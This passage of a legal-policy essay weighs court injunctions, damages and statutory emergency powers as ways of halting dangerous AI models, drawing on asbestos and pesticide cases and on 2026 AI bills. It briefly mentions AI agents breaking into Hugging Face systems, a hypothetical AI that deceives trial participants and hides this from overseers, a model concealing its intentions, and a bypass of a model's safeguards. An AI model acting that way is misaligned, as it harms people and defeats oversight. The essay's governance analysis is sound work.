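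Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the court, explained why a judge is badly placed to set emissions caps. The decision requires weighing the environmental benefit of a lower cap against the country's energy needs and the risk of economic disruption. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employs experts in this work, and it can commission studies, publish a draft rule and invite anyone to comment. A judge has a few law clerks and whatever evidence the parties bring. Justice Antonin Scalia had been blunter at a 2006 hearing on greenhouse gases. When a lawyer corrected him for naming the wrong layer of the atmosphere, he replied, "I'm not a scientist", and added that this was why he did not want to deal with global warming.

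This argument applies to every court and is probably stronger for AI than for power stations, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the defendants.

The holding of the case is much narrower. Federal judges had developed their own nuisance law for pollution that crosses state lines, but that law gives way once Congress has dealt with the subject, a rule known as displacement. Congress had given the EPA authority over carbon dioxide in the Clean Air Act, and that ended the federal nuisance claim, as it would have even if the EPA had decided to do nothing. Michael Gerrard, who directed Columbia University's Center for Climate Change Law, wrote soon after the decision that it rested entirely on displacement. Ginsburg's remarks about expertise explain why it made sense for Congress to choose an agency, but she did not say that a court must turn a case away when Congress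 has put no one in charge.

The justices also left the states' claims under state nuisance law undecided. A federal statute can override state law too, but Ginsburg noted that this requires clearer evidence of what Congress intended. So OpenAI could quote her on the limits of judges in any court, but the holding would not defeat Florida's nuisance claim.

### What the judges did about asbestos

Ginsburg wrote that judges may not commission scientific studies or convene groups of experts. Nearly forty years earlier, Miles Lord, a federal trial judge in Minnesota, had done something very close to both. The Eighth Circuit's decision on appeal in that case, *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), is the best evidence that courts can handle uncertain science.

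Reserve Mining crushed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior under a 1947 state permit. The federal government sued over water pollution in 1972, and three states and several environmental groups eventually joined. In June 1973 the plaintiffs also alleged that the waste and the plant's dust contained fibres practically identical to a kind of asbestos. Duluth and other towns drew their drinking water from the lake. Doctors knew that workers who breathed heavy asbestos dust died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate, but nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres did any harm or how much of the dust was safe to breathe.

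Lord appointed his own experts and had them supervise studies. In one, researchers used electron microscopes to compare tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years with tissue from Houston, where the water had no asbestos. The Duluth samples were virtually free of fibres from the plant. In another study, an expert averaged the fibre counts from five sites in Silver Bay and found that the average exceeded the count in St. Paul by more than chance could explain.

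The appeal judges noticed that the plaintiffs' main medical witness had said before the tissue study that finding no fibres would mean no danger so far, but that the plaintiffs argued afterwards that the samples were too small to settle anything. They also noticed that a calculation comparing Duluth residents with asbestos workers assumed twice the average fibre concentration that Lord had found. A careful non-scientist can catch mistakes like these when each side has a reason to point them out.

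The judges concluded that harm was not more likely than not, and that they could not forecast any rise in cancer. But they found a "reasonable medical concern", which Arnold Brown, the principal court-appointed expert, shared. Brown could not predict that anyone would fall ill, but as a doctor he wanted a known human carcinogen out of the water. The judges decided that this concern justified an order but not an immediate shutdown. Reserve had to start reducing its dust at once and had a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land or close.

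So judges can weigh a risk that scientists have not settled, but the trial took 139 days over nine months, with more than 100 witnesses and over 1,600 exhibits. AI developers can release a new model in less than nine months, and a judge considering a temporary restraining order has only days to decide. The asbestos experts could also draw on studies of workers who had died from exposure, while nobody has comparable data on AI systems that escape human control.

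The case is also a weaker precedent for public nuisance than it looks. The Eighth Circuit declined to apply federal nuisance law to the dust because the evidence did not show a health hazard across state lines. It relied on Minnesota's pollution rules and a state statute that makes any breach of them a public nuisance, and it saw no need to decide whether the dust would have been a nuisance apart from those rules. Plaintiffs suing AI companies have far fewer such rules to cite.

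Judges still have the tools that Lord used. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert, although judges rarely do. They can also appoint a special master, an outsider who takes on a complicated part of a case, but they can't delegate too much. In 1998 a federal appeals court cancelled the appointment of Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, as special master in a dispute between the government and Microsoft, because the trial judge had given him too much of the case to decide. Technical help worked better in the government's later antitrust case against Microsoft, once there was an order to enforce. The 2002 settlement set up a committee of three software experts who could inspect the company's source code. A similar committee could check whether an AI developer was keeping its agents off the internet during tests. It would be less useful to a judge who had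 to decide within a week whether the next model is too dangerous to train.

### Fuller's spider web

Even a judge with excellent scientific advice would face another difficulty. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), argues that a task is unsuitable for courts if the people affected could not meaningfully take part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. Fuller called such tasks polycentric, or many-centred, and compared them to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. Pulling twice as hard does not simply double each tension, because a weak strand may snap and rearrange the whole pattern.

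One of his examples is a court that sets prices. Raising the price of aluminium affects the demand for dozens of steels and plastics, and each of those changes has further effects. Many people would be involved, and the court might not know whose evidence it needed until it had chosen the new price, because a three-cent rise would have different consequences from a four-cent rise.

A halt order has the same problem, because it could affect many people besides the five companies and four nonprofits the judge would hear from. A three-month ban on training would mostly hurt the defendants and their suppliers. A three-year ban might send customers and researchers to developers abroad, which would also affect anyone put at risk by a less careful foreign company. An exception for safety research would involve academics and small laboratories, and would lead to a long argument about what counts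 as safety research.

This is a good argument against a court designing AI policy in detail, but it does not rule out every order. Fuller conceded that the distinction is a matter of degree and that almost every case has some polycentric elements. In his example, a court holds that a railway was negligent because it had no underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the company may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during the blasting could kill more people than the underpasses save. Since this is an ordinary negligence suit brought after an accident, using Fuller's argument to oppose injunctions also calls damages into question.

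The Reserve Mining case was also polycentric. According to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, the plant produced 12 percent of the nation's iron ore, and steelworkers, steel companies, three states and every town on that stretch of the lake had something at stake. The appeal judges ruled that the discharge had to end and left the company and Minnesota to negotiate where the waste would go, including a proposed site seven miles inland that would cost about $243 million. Fuller believed that only management and agreement between the parties suit polycentric problems, and the court in effect made the parties use the second. A judge could similarly order an AI developer to stop its agents from reaching other people's computers and let the developer propose how.

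### When one judge gets it wrong

A mistaken halt order could take a tool away from millions of people who were never in court. Such an order can depend heavily on one judge. Judge Lord closed the Silver Bay plant on April 20, 1974, because he believed it endangered thousands of lives and that the company was refusing to consider alternatives. The appeal judges looked at the same evidence and found no emergency. In January 1976 they removed Lord from the case because they concluded that he had become an advocate for one side.

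*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that court errors in damages suits also discourage some companies from doing useful work, because they cannot predict when they will have to pay. The paper recommends that the state find out in advance how risky firms are and set safety standards accordingly. A company that met the standard would face smaller penalties in court or, in some situations, none. The argument is about damages, but an unpredictable ban would presumably deter investors even more than an unpredictable fine.

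Appeal courts can correct a bad order quickly, as the Eighth Circuit did when it suspended Judge Lord's order after two days. In June 1974, in *Reserve Mining Company v. United States*, it extended the suspension by 70 days, on condition that the company take prompt steps towards ending the discharges. That decision was also a judgment about risk. At 67,000 tons a day, the plant could have put another 4.7 million tons of waste into the lake during those 70 days. If the water had been as dangerous as Lord believed, a later ruling could not have undone the harm to the people who drank it.

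The best reply to the claim that courts should stay out is that once somebody has filed a motion, the judge has to grant or refuse it, and refusing leaves the public to bear whatever risk there is. Supporters of the claim can fairly answer that a judge who refuses has found only that the plaintiff did not prove enough, and that an agency or legislature can still act. But that helps little if the harm comes first. The reply shows that a judge cannot avoid the question, but not which side the judge should favor when the evidence is inconclusive.

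### Leaving it to elected bodies

Many critics would prefer elected representatives to decide because AI has benefits as well as risks. A nuisance trial is set up to hear from the people an activity threatens and the company responsible, not from a patient who might live longer if AI speeds up the search for a drug. A legislature can hear from that patient, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result.

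Federal courts address this concern through the political question doctrine. Under *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a federal court should decline a case if, for example, the Constitution gives the issue to another branch, no workable legal standard exists for deciding it, or the court would first have to make a policy choice that belongs to the elected branches. OpenAI raised the doctrine in *Hunt*, but the judge did not rule on it.

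The doctrine has a mixed record in nuisance cases. In 2005 a federal trial judge used it to dismiss the suit against the power companies, reasoning that only the elected branches could balance the environmental, economic and foreign-policy interests involved. The appeals court disagreed in 2009, reasoning that the states had brought an ordinary nuisance claim of the kind courts had long known how to decide. At the Supreme Court, the eight justices taking part split evenly on whether the case belonged in court, which left the appeals court's decision to hear it in place. They then ruled for the companies on displacement.

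The federal doctrine also does not bind state courts, because it concerns the relationship between federal judges and the other branches of the federal government. States have their own versions, and a judge in Florida or California could still decide that AI policy belongs to the legislature. But a defendant there cannot expect to win just by citing *Baker v. Carr*.

Another reply is that a nuisance ruling need not be final. In 1852 the Supreme Court held that a suspension bridge at Wheeling unlawfully obstructed steamboats on the Ohio River and ordered its owners to raise it or take it down. Within months, Congress passed a law declaring the bridge lawful, and the Court upheld that law in 1856. If a California judge stopped five companies from training new models, Congress could likewise pass a law allowing them to continue.

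Seen this way, the disagreement is about what should happen until legislators act, which may take a long time. Without a court order, the developers continue, and people who fear the technology have to get a law passed. An order would shift that burden to the developers, which is an argument for issuing one, because they have money and lobbyists and could probably get Congress's attention sooner than the victims of a hack could. The argument against an order is that a company could lose its position in even a few months if its foreign competitors do not have to wait, and a later statute would not restore it.

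### Second-guessing an agency

Critics also point to federal judges' attempts to supervise nuclear regulators. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, including its waste. An appeals court had thrown out the rule because it thought the Atomic Energy Commission's procedures were inadequate, even though they met the statute's requirements. The justices unanimously reversed that decision and told lower courts to stop inventing extra procedures. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy" and that judges were not to reopen that choice under the guise of reviewing an agency.

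The court reviewed a later version of the rule in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. Everyone agreed that this was uncertain. The court still upheld the assumption, saying that judges must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Japanese judges have sometimes been much less deferential and have stopped reactors that Japan's regulator had approved.

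These decisions are about authority, so they do not prove that the lower courts had the science wrong. A dispute over leaded petrol is better evidence that judges can misjudge a risk. The EPA ordered refiners to phase out most of the lead, and in January 1975 a panel of federal appeals judges in Washington rejected the rule. According to the Eighth Circuit, the panel thought that only past harm could convincingly prove future harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented, arguing that a fairly low probability of harm can justify action if the consequences are terrible enough. The full court reheard the case in 1976 and narrowly upheld the rule, with Wright writing for the majority. Lead turned out to be very bad for children, so the panel's decision would have done serious harm if it had stood.

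But that mistake was to block a precaution, whereas opponents of halt orders fear that judges will impose too many precautions. All three cases also involved an agency that had studied the danger and made a decision. With AI there is usually no such decision to defer to. Congress has not chosen to "at least try" superintelligence or set up a commission to license it. A judge who hears a nuisance claim against an AI developer is often the first official to examine sworn evidence. In the asbestos case, the federal government and the state were on the plaintiffs' side, so the judges were not overruling a regulator there either.

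*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) offers little support for a larger role for courts, though some supporters of that role might cite it. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of accepting any reasonable reading by an agency. The ruling concerns legal interpretation, where judges are the experts, and leaves deference to agencies on facts and predictions largely intact. In 2025 the same court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews.

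*Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 greenhouse gas case, is more useful. The EPA had refused to regulate carbon dioxide from new cars, partly because it thought regulation would be bad policy. The Supreme Court told the agency to determine whether these emissions endanger the public, as the statute required, or to give a reason the statute allowed for not doing so. The Court did not decide how dangerous carbon dioxide is. A court can therefore force somebody with expertise to assess a risk without assessing it itself. This works only if a statute already requires that assessment, and in most of the AI suits no statute does.

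### Damages instead of a ban

If judges are bad at predicting harm, they could wait for it and make the company pay. The threat of a large bill should make developers careful, and no court would have to guess about the future. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, worked out when this is better than controlling an activity directly. It depends on four things:

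- **Knowledge.** If a company understands its own risks better than the state does, the state should generally wait, because actual harm is evidence of danger. If the state knows more, it should act early.
- **Ability to pay.** A company has little reason to fear a bill far larger than everything it owns.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may never find out who hurt them, or may find out decades later.
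- **Administrative cost.** Most risky acts hurt nobody, so it is cheaper to deal only with the ones that do.

For advanced AI, some of these factors favour waiting for harm and others favour acting earlier. Developers know more about their models than any court, which favours waiting, although the nonprofits allege that even the developers do not know how to control the models. Administrative cost matters less than usual because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit varies. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke into its systems, but the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot might never learn that one was used.

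Damages deter poorly when the person who causes harm can't pay for it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives an example. An act earns the person who does it 50 but has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 100 and society would be better off without the act. If he has to pay only when harm occurs, he is deterred only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. If the state charges him 100 for the act itself, he is deterred as long as he has 50. The gap between the assets needed in the two cases grows as the harm becomes less likely and larger, and an AI catastrophe is an extreme case.

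Shavell's analysis supports early action against the worst risks, but it less clearly supports early action by a court. He thinks injunctions work well against dangers that ordinary people can recognise without technical knowledge, such as vicious dogs and foul smells, and particularly against activities that are continuing or have already done harm. He would leave the design of a nuclear power station to a public regulator, because neighbours cannot inspect it and would not understand what they saw. AI poses both kinds of danger. A librarian whose server an AI agent has broken into can tell that something is wrong without understanding neural networks. Predicting whether a model will be able to deceive its developers after another year of training is much more like assessing the design of a reactor.

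Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has tried to make damages work for catastrophic risks. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's own loss, in near-miss cases. Suppose a company deploys an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system tricks people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

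Weil thinks ordinary damages are not enough because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $100 billion could lose at most $100 billion in the catastrophe, so it would treat a 0.2 percent chance of it as a $200 million risk, when the real risk is $2 billion. Insurance would not close the gap, since policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, as Weil told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

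Weil argues mainly against detailed safety regulation, but one of the arguments applies equally to injunctions. Anyone who wants to reduce a risk has to estimate it. A judge asked for a halt order has to do so earlier and with less information than a jury, which makes its estimate after the system has failed and can learn from how it failed.

American law would have to change before any of this could work. A plaintiff can normally get punitive damages only by proving malice or recklessness, which would be hard in most AI cases. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in the clinical trial example they are 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that state courts could drop the malice requirement, but prefers legislation because companies need to know the rules in advance.

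The hacks in the summer of 2026 look like the near misses that Weil had in mind. In principle, the victims could sue for their modest losses and ask a jury to add the expected cost of something far worse. But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) admits that this approach fails if a catastrophe is likely to arrive without warning. If a model hid its intentions until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier lawsuits, so damages would be no substitute for stopping the company beforehand.

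To deal with companies that underestimate such dangers, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. This was still part of the proposal in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's notice for a talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey also expect the availability of insurance to affect how much liability it is reasonable to impose. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that could neither buy a policy nor set aside enough money could not deploy the model. If Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable losses is right, and the law required cover on that scale, an underwriter's refusal to insure a model could stop its release as effectively as a judge's halt order.

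## The case for emergency powers written into statute

Insurance could stop a dangerous AI model only if a legislature had first required it. Supporters of the third view want legislators to go further and decide in advance who may halt an AI system, on what proof and how quickly. They agree with the plaintiffs that some dangers are too urgent to leave until a trial, and with the critics that a judge should not have to make up the standard during an emergency. Several American imminent-hazard statutes already let an agency, and sometimes a citizen, quickly obtain an order against a danger before it hurts anyone.

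### How the existing powers work

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal law on waste, contains two of these powers. Section 7003 belongs to the EPA, and section 7002(a)(1)(B) is its twin for private citizens. Here they are beside four others:

| Power | Who acts | Required showing | How soon | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA, section 7003 | EPA | Waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment | EPA can issue its own order once it has the evidence, or ask a federal judge for one | A court, usually when EPA sues to enforce its order |
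| RCRA, section 7002(a)(1)(B) | Any person | The same | After 90 days' notice to EPA, the state and the polluter, or at once for some hazardous-waste violations | A judge decides first, then ordinary appeal |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 12 | Consumer Product Safety Commission | A product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury | When a federal judge grants it, including temporarily | A judge decides first, then ordinary appeal |
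| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 7 | EPA | A chemical presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury, whatever a ban would cost | When a federal judge grants it, including temporarily | A judge decides first, then ordinary appeal |
| Pesticide law, section 6(c) | EPA | Continued use during the slower process of cancellation would probably cause unreasonable harm | Immediately in an emergency; otherwise the maker has five days to request a hearing | In an emergency, a judge can review the order at once, but only for arbitrariness or faulty procedure |
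| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 505(e) | The health secretary, who cannot delegate the decision | A drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health" | Immediately | A fast hearing afterwards, then the courts |

The biggest difference is who has to go to court. The consumer-product and chemical laws require the agency to persuade a judge before it can stop anything, while the pesticide and drug laws let officials stop sales first and the manufacturer has to challenge them afterwards. The AI bills differ from one another in the same way.

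Section 303 of the Clean Air Act offers a compromise. EPA normally asks a judge for an order, but it can issue one itself if a lawsuit would be too slow. An order EPA issues itself lapses after 60 days unless the agency sues within that time. EPA (1999) described section 303 to its staff as an effective authority against imminent and substantial endangerment.

The chemical law also defines a risk as "imminent" if it is likely to cause injury before EPA could finish an ordinary rule against it. The time limit therefore depends on how long normal rulemaking takes instead of a fixed number of days. If an AI regulator needed a year to write a rule about agents that escape from test environments, any serious harm likely to happen within that year would be imminent, even if nobody expected it next week.

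### "May present" and the Penobscot River

Courts have interpreted RCRA's wording most fully, and the best example is *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt, Inc.* (2006), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers most of New England. A chemical plant in Orrington, Maine, which Mallinckrodt owned from 1967 to 1982, put tons of mercury-laden waste into the Penobscot River before it closed in 2000. EPA and the state had spent years arguing with the company about the site, but EPA showed little interest in the lower river, so two environmental groups sued under the citizen provision. Their main request was a modest one, that Mallinckrodt pay for an independent study of whether the mercury was doing harm.

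Their main expert, the aquatic biologist Robert Livingston, thought serious harm "highly likely" but admitted he had not done the research to establish it. The trial judge had other evidence too. Sediment in the lower Penobscot contained five times as much mercury as sediment in a comparable river, and microbes were converting the metal into methylmercury, a poison that builds up in fish and in the animals that eat them. After a nine-day trial, the judge ordered the study. The laboratory work alone would probably cost about $4 million.

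Mallinckrodt argued on appeal that the statute required a risk of grave harm that was more likely than not to happen. The appeal judges disagreed, and they took the phrase apart word by word:

- **Endangerment** means a threat of harm, so nobody has to have been hurt.
- **May** lowers the bar again. The original section 7003 covered waste that "is presenting" a danger. Congress changed this to "may present" in 1980 and reused the new wording when it let citizens sue in 1984.
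- **Substantial** means that the possible harm is serious.
- **Imminent** describes the threat, not the harm. If a company releases a carcinogen today that may cause cancer in twenty years, the threat is already near.

The plaintiffs therefore needed to show only a "reasonable prospect" of a serious, near-term threat. Under the trial judge's test, a court would still refuse relief if the risk was remote in time, completely speculative or trivial.

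This standard is much easier to meet than the *Winter* test for a preliminary injunction, which requires likely irreparable harm. In *Hunt*, the judge counted words such as "could" and "may" against the plaintiff, but Congress wrote "may" into this one. A citizen suing in federal court must still satisfy the Constitution's standing rules.

The law also made it easier to obtain a remedy. The appeal judges agreed that a court should weigh hardships before issuing an injunction, but they saw "a congressional thumb on the scale" in favour of cleaning up. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the study's benefits would exceed its cost, and Mallinckrodt's failure to propose anything cheaper counted against it.

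The company also argued that elected officials, not judges, should decide which risks society accepts. The judges replied that taking over environmental policy would be a usurpation, but that refusing a task Congress had validly given them would be "no less offensive". This is a good answer to the objections about judges' authority that defendants raise in nuisance cases. It is a weaker answer to the worry about judges' expertise, though the judges pointed out that federal courts regularly handle difficult technical evidence in patent cases.

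Congress has to be explicit if it wants courts to depart from the usual test for preliminary injunctions. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied that four-part test, known as the *Winter* test, to the federal labour board's requests because Congress had not clearly told courts to do otherwise. An AI bill that merely let a judge grant "appropriate" relief would probably still require the government to meet the same test.

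The lenient wording does not guarantee a win either. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a landowner could not use the citizen provision to recover the cost of a finished clean-up, because the waste no longer threatened anyone. Segall, Gates and Maguire (2018), in *Defeating RCRA Claims*, advise defendants in these suits to argue that the danger is not imminent.

The Penobscot case is also a weaker model for an AI halt than the wording suggests. The plant had already closed, so the order took no product away from anyone. The case was also slow. The trial took place in March 2002, the judge approved a study plan in August 2005, and the appeal ended in December 2006. A court did not approve a settlement over the clean-up itself, for at least $187 million, until 2022. Congress can lower the standard of proof, but it needs a separate provision to make anyone act quickly.

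### How often officials use them

Officials have rarely used the faster powers. The health secretary has been able to suspend a drug in an emergency since 1962, but the only well-known use came in 1977. Phenformin, a diabetes drug, could cause a build-up of acid in the blood that was often fatal. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee recommended withdrawing it in October 1976. The following April, the Health Research Group petitioned for an emergency suspension. The group was part of Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing the AI developers in San Francisco. Joseph Califano, the secretary, suspended the drug in July and gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments. A federal judge refused to block the order.

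The Consumer Product Safety Commission's best-known use of section 12 concerned all-terrain vehicles, which had killed hundreds of people, many of them children. The government sued five companies in December 1987, about a year after the commission had voted to do so, and filed a settlement at the same time. The companies agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models and to offer training, but they did not have to refund people who already owned one. The statute therefore produced results more as a bargaining threat than as an emergency order.

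In August 2024, EPA suspended the weedkiller DCPA, its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. If a pregnant woman worked with the chemical, it could disrupt her unborn baby's thyroid hormones and lower the child's IQ. EPA had asked the manufacturer, AMVAC, for a thyroid study in 2013 but did not receive it until 2022. The agency published its risk assessment in 2023, then took more than a year to act. Once EPA decided there was an emergency, its order took effect immediately.

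A rarely used power may still be useful, since companies may withdraw dangerous products because they know the government could force them to. But officials had worried about phenformin, the vehicles and DCPA long before they acted. In each case they also had physical evidence or medical data of a kind an AI regulator might not have.

### Whether any of them reaches a hosted AI model

Most capable AI models run on the developer's own computers, and customers use them over the internet. These models are not waste, chemicals, pesticides or drugs, so five of the six powers in the table do not apply. EPA could use the Clean Air Act against the gas turbines that power a data centre, but the turbines' emissions are unrelated to the dangers people fear from the model.

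The consumer-product law is a closer fit. It applies to an "article" that a company makes or distributes for consumers' use, and a lawyer could argue that a chatbot is one. That argument is hard to make, because a subscriber receives a service and the "article" never leaves the developer's servers. Even if a court accepted it, section 12 would cover only risks of death, illness and severe injury. It might apply to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide, but would not apply to an agent that breaks into a library's database or a model still in training.

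The FDA can regulate software as a medical device, and it can order a manufacturer to immediately stop distributing a device that will probably cause serious harm or death. The manufacturer then gets a hearing within ten days. Supporters of emergency powers want a similar power for AI, but the FDA's power depends on the software's intended use. A general chatbot that answers medical questions may fall outside the law if its developer does not market it for diagnosis or treatment.

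The Federal Trade Commission has the broadest existing power. It can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction against a company that is breaking, or is about to break, the law against unfair and deceptive practices. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to injure consumers substantially, so the commission could sue over a hosted model. But this is a general consumer-protection power, and the judge still has to weigh the commission's chance of winning. It would be hard to apply to the training of a model that no consumer has used.

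No existing imminent-hazard statute clearly covers a hosted, general-purpose AI model. Attorneys general and nonprofits have turned to public nuisance partly for that reason.

### What the states have passed

California nearly filled this gap in the law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took an enormous amount of computing to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, developers would also have needed the ability to shut it down completely.

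The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that broke these rules. Legislators reduced the penalties available before any harm occurred, partly at Anthropic's urging, but kept the injunction. The bill would have made the court's authority clear, but a judge would still have had to decide what made a risk unreasonable while the science was unsettled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

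Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. Large developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release or a training run, so the state would need some other law to act on a report that a model was about to kill people.

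New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to SB 53. The amended law requires safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours, and takes effect in January 2027.

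### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government had already stopped two models without a new statute or a court order. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. According to the company, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which let the model identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The order cut off only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models returned on July 1.

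This is a strong example of how quickly such powers can work. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so Anthropic had little chance of a quick legal challenge.

The legal basis was weak, though. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog gives reasons to doubt two possible grounds in the export regulations. The first treats access by a foreigner as an export, but a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The second relies on the official list of controlled items, but the entry that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

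Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It added that the government's bad relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush the company. A published standard would not have removed that suspicion entirely, but Anthropic would have known what it had to comply with, and a judge could have checked the decision against the standard.

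An executive order that same month had set up a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have made it compulsory without some statutory authority. In practice, companies may have little choice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes the arrangement as de facto licensing, and notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it.

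### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach became public. It would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including loss of control. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A company without a kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine for ignoring an order would total $7.3 billion over a year, which the richest developers could conceivably pay for a while if they thought the next model was worth it.

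Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get.

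#### Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic published a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while avoiding overly broad powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI released eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block anything.

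The legislative version, which Politico published in October after Anthropic circulated it privately, disappointed many people who had liked the framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's conditions for blocking a model's release or use. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve either more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove all this, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

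The instructions to the judge matter just as much. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

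RCRA covers a danger that "may" be imminent, and the judges in the Penobscot case thought the statute tilted towards a remedy. Anthropic's draft has stricter wording, and any tilt in it favours the developer. Calvin's complaint is perhaps a little overstated, because Commerce would tell the judge what might happen without an order. But a developer's lawyers would point to the omission.

The draft would also affect the existing lawsuits. Hashim reports that it is meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. It would probably end the San Francisco nonprofits' request to stop five developers, and much of Florida's request to stop new models at OpenAI. Florida's requests about children would have a better chance, since the draft leaves child-safety laws in place.

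*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and disputes a post by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answering critics of the company's draft bill. Cimino conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and promised to revise the section on state law. He wrote that the company wanted courts to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Under the workplace safety law, the labour secretary asks a federal judge for an order, and the judge can grant one without notice for up to five days.

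Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the comparison was badly wrong because a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, whereas losing control of an advanced model might be impossible to undo. He would halt the model first and argue afterwards, with a formal procedure and a quick route to court. This seems right for the gravest dangers, because a mistaken order can be lifted within days, while the harm from a catastrophe would last much longer. It is less convincing for a lesser danger that a developer could fix by switching off one feature.

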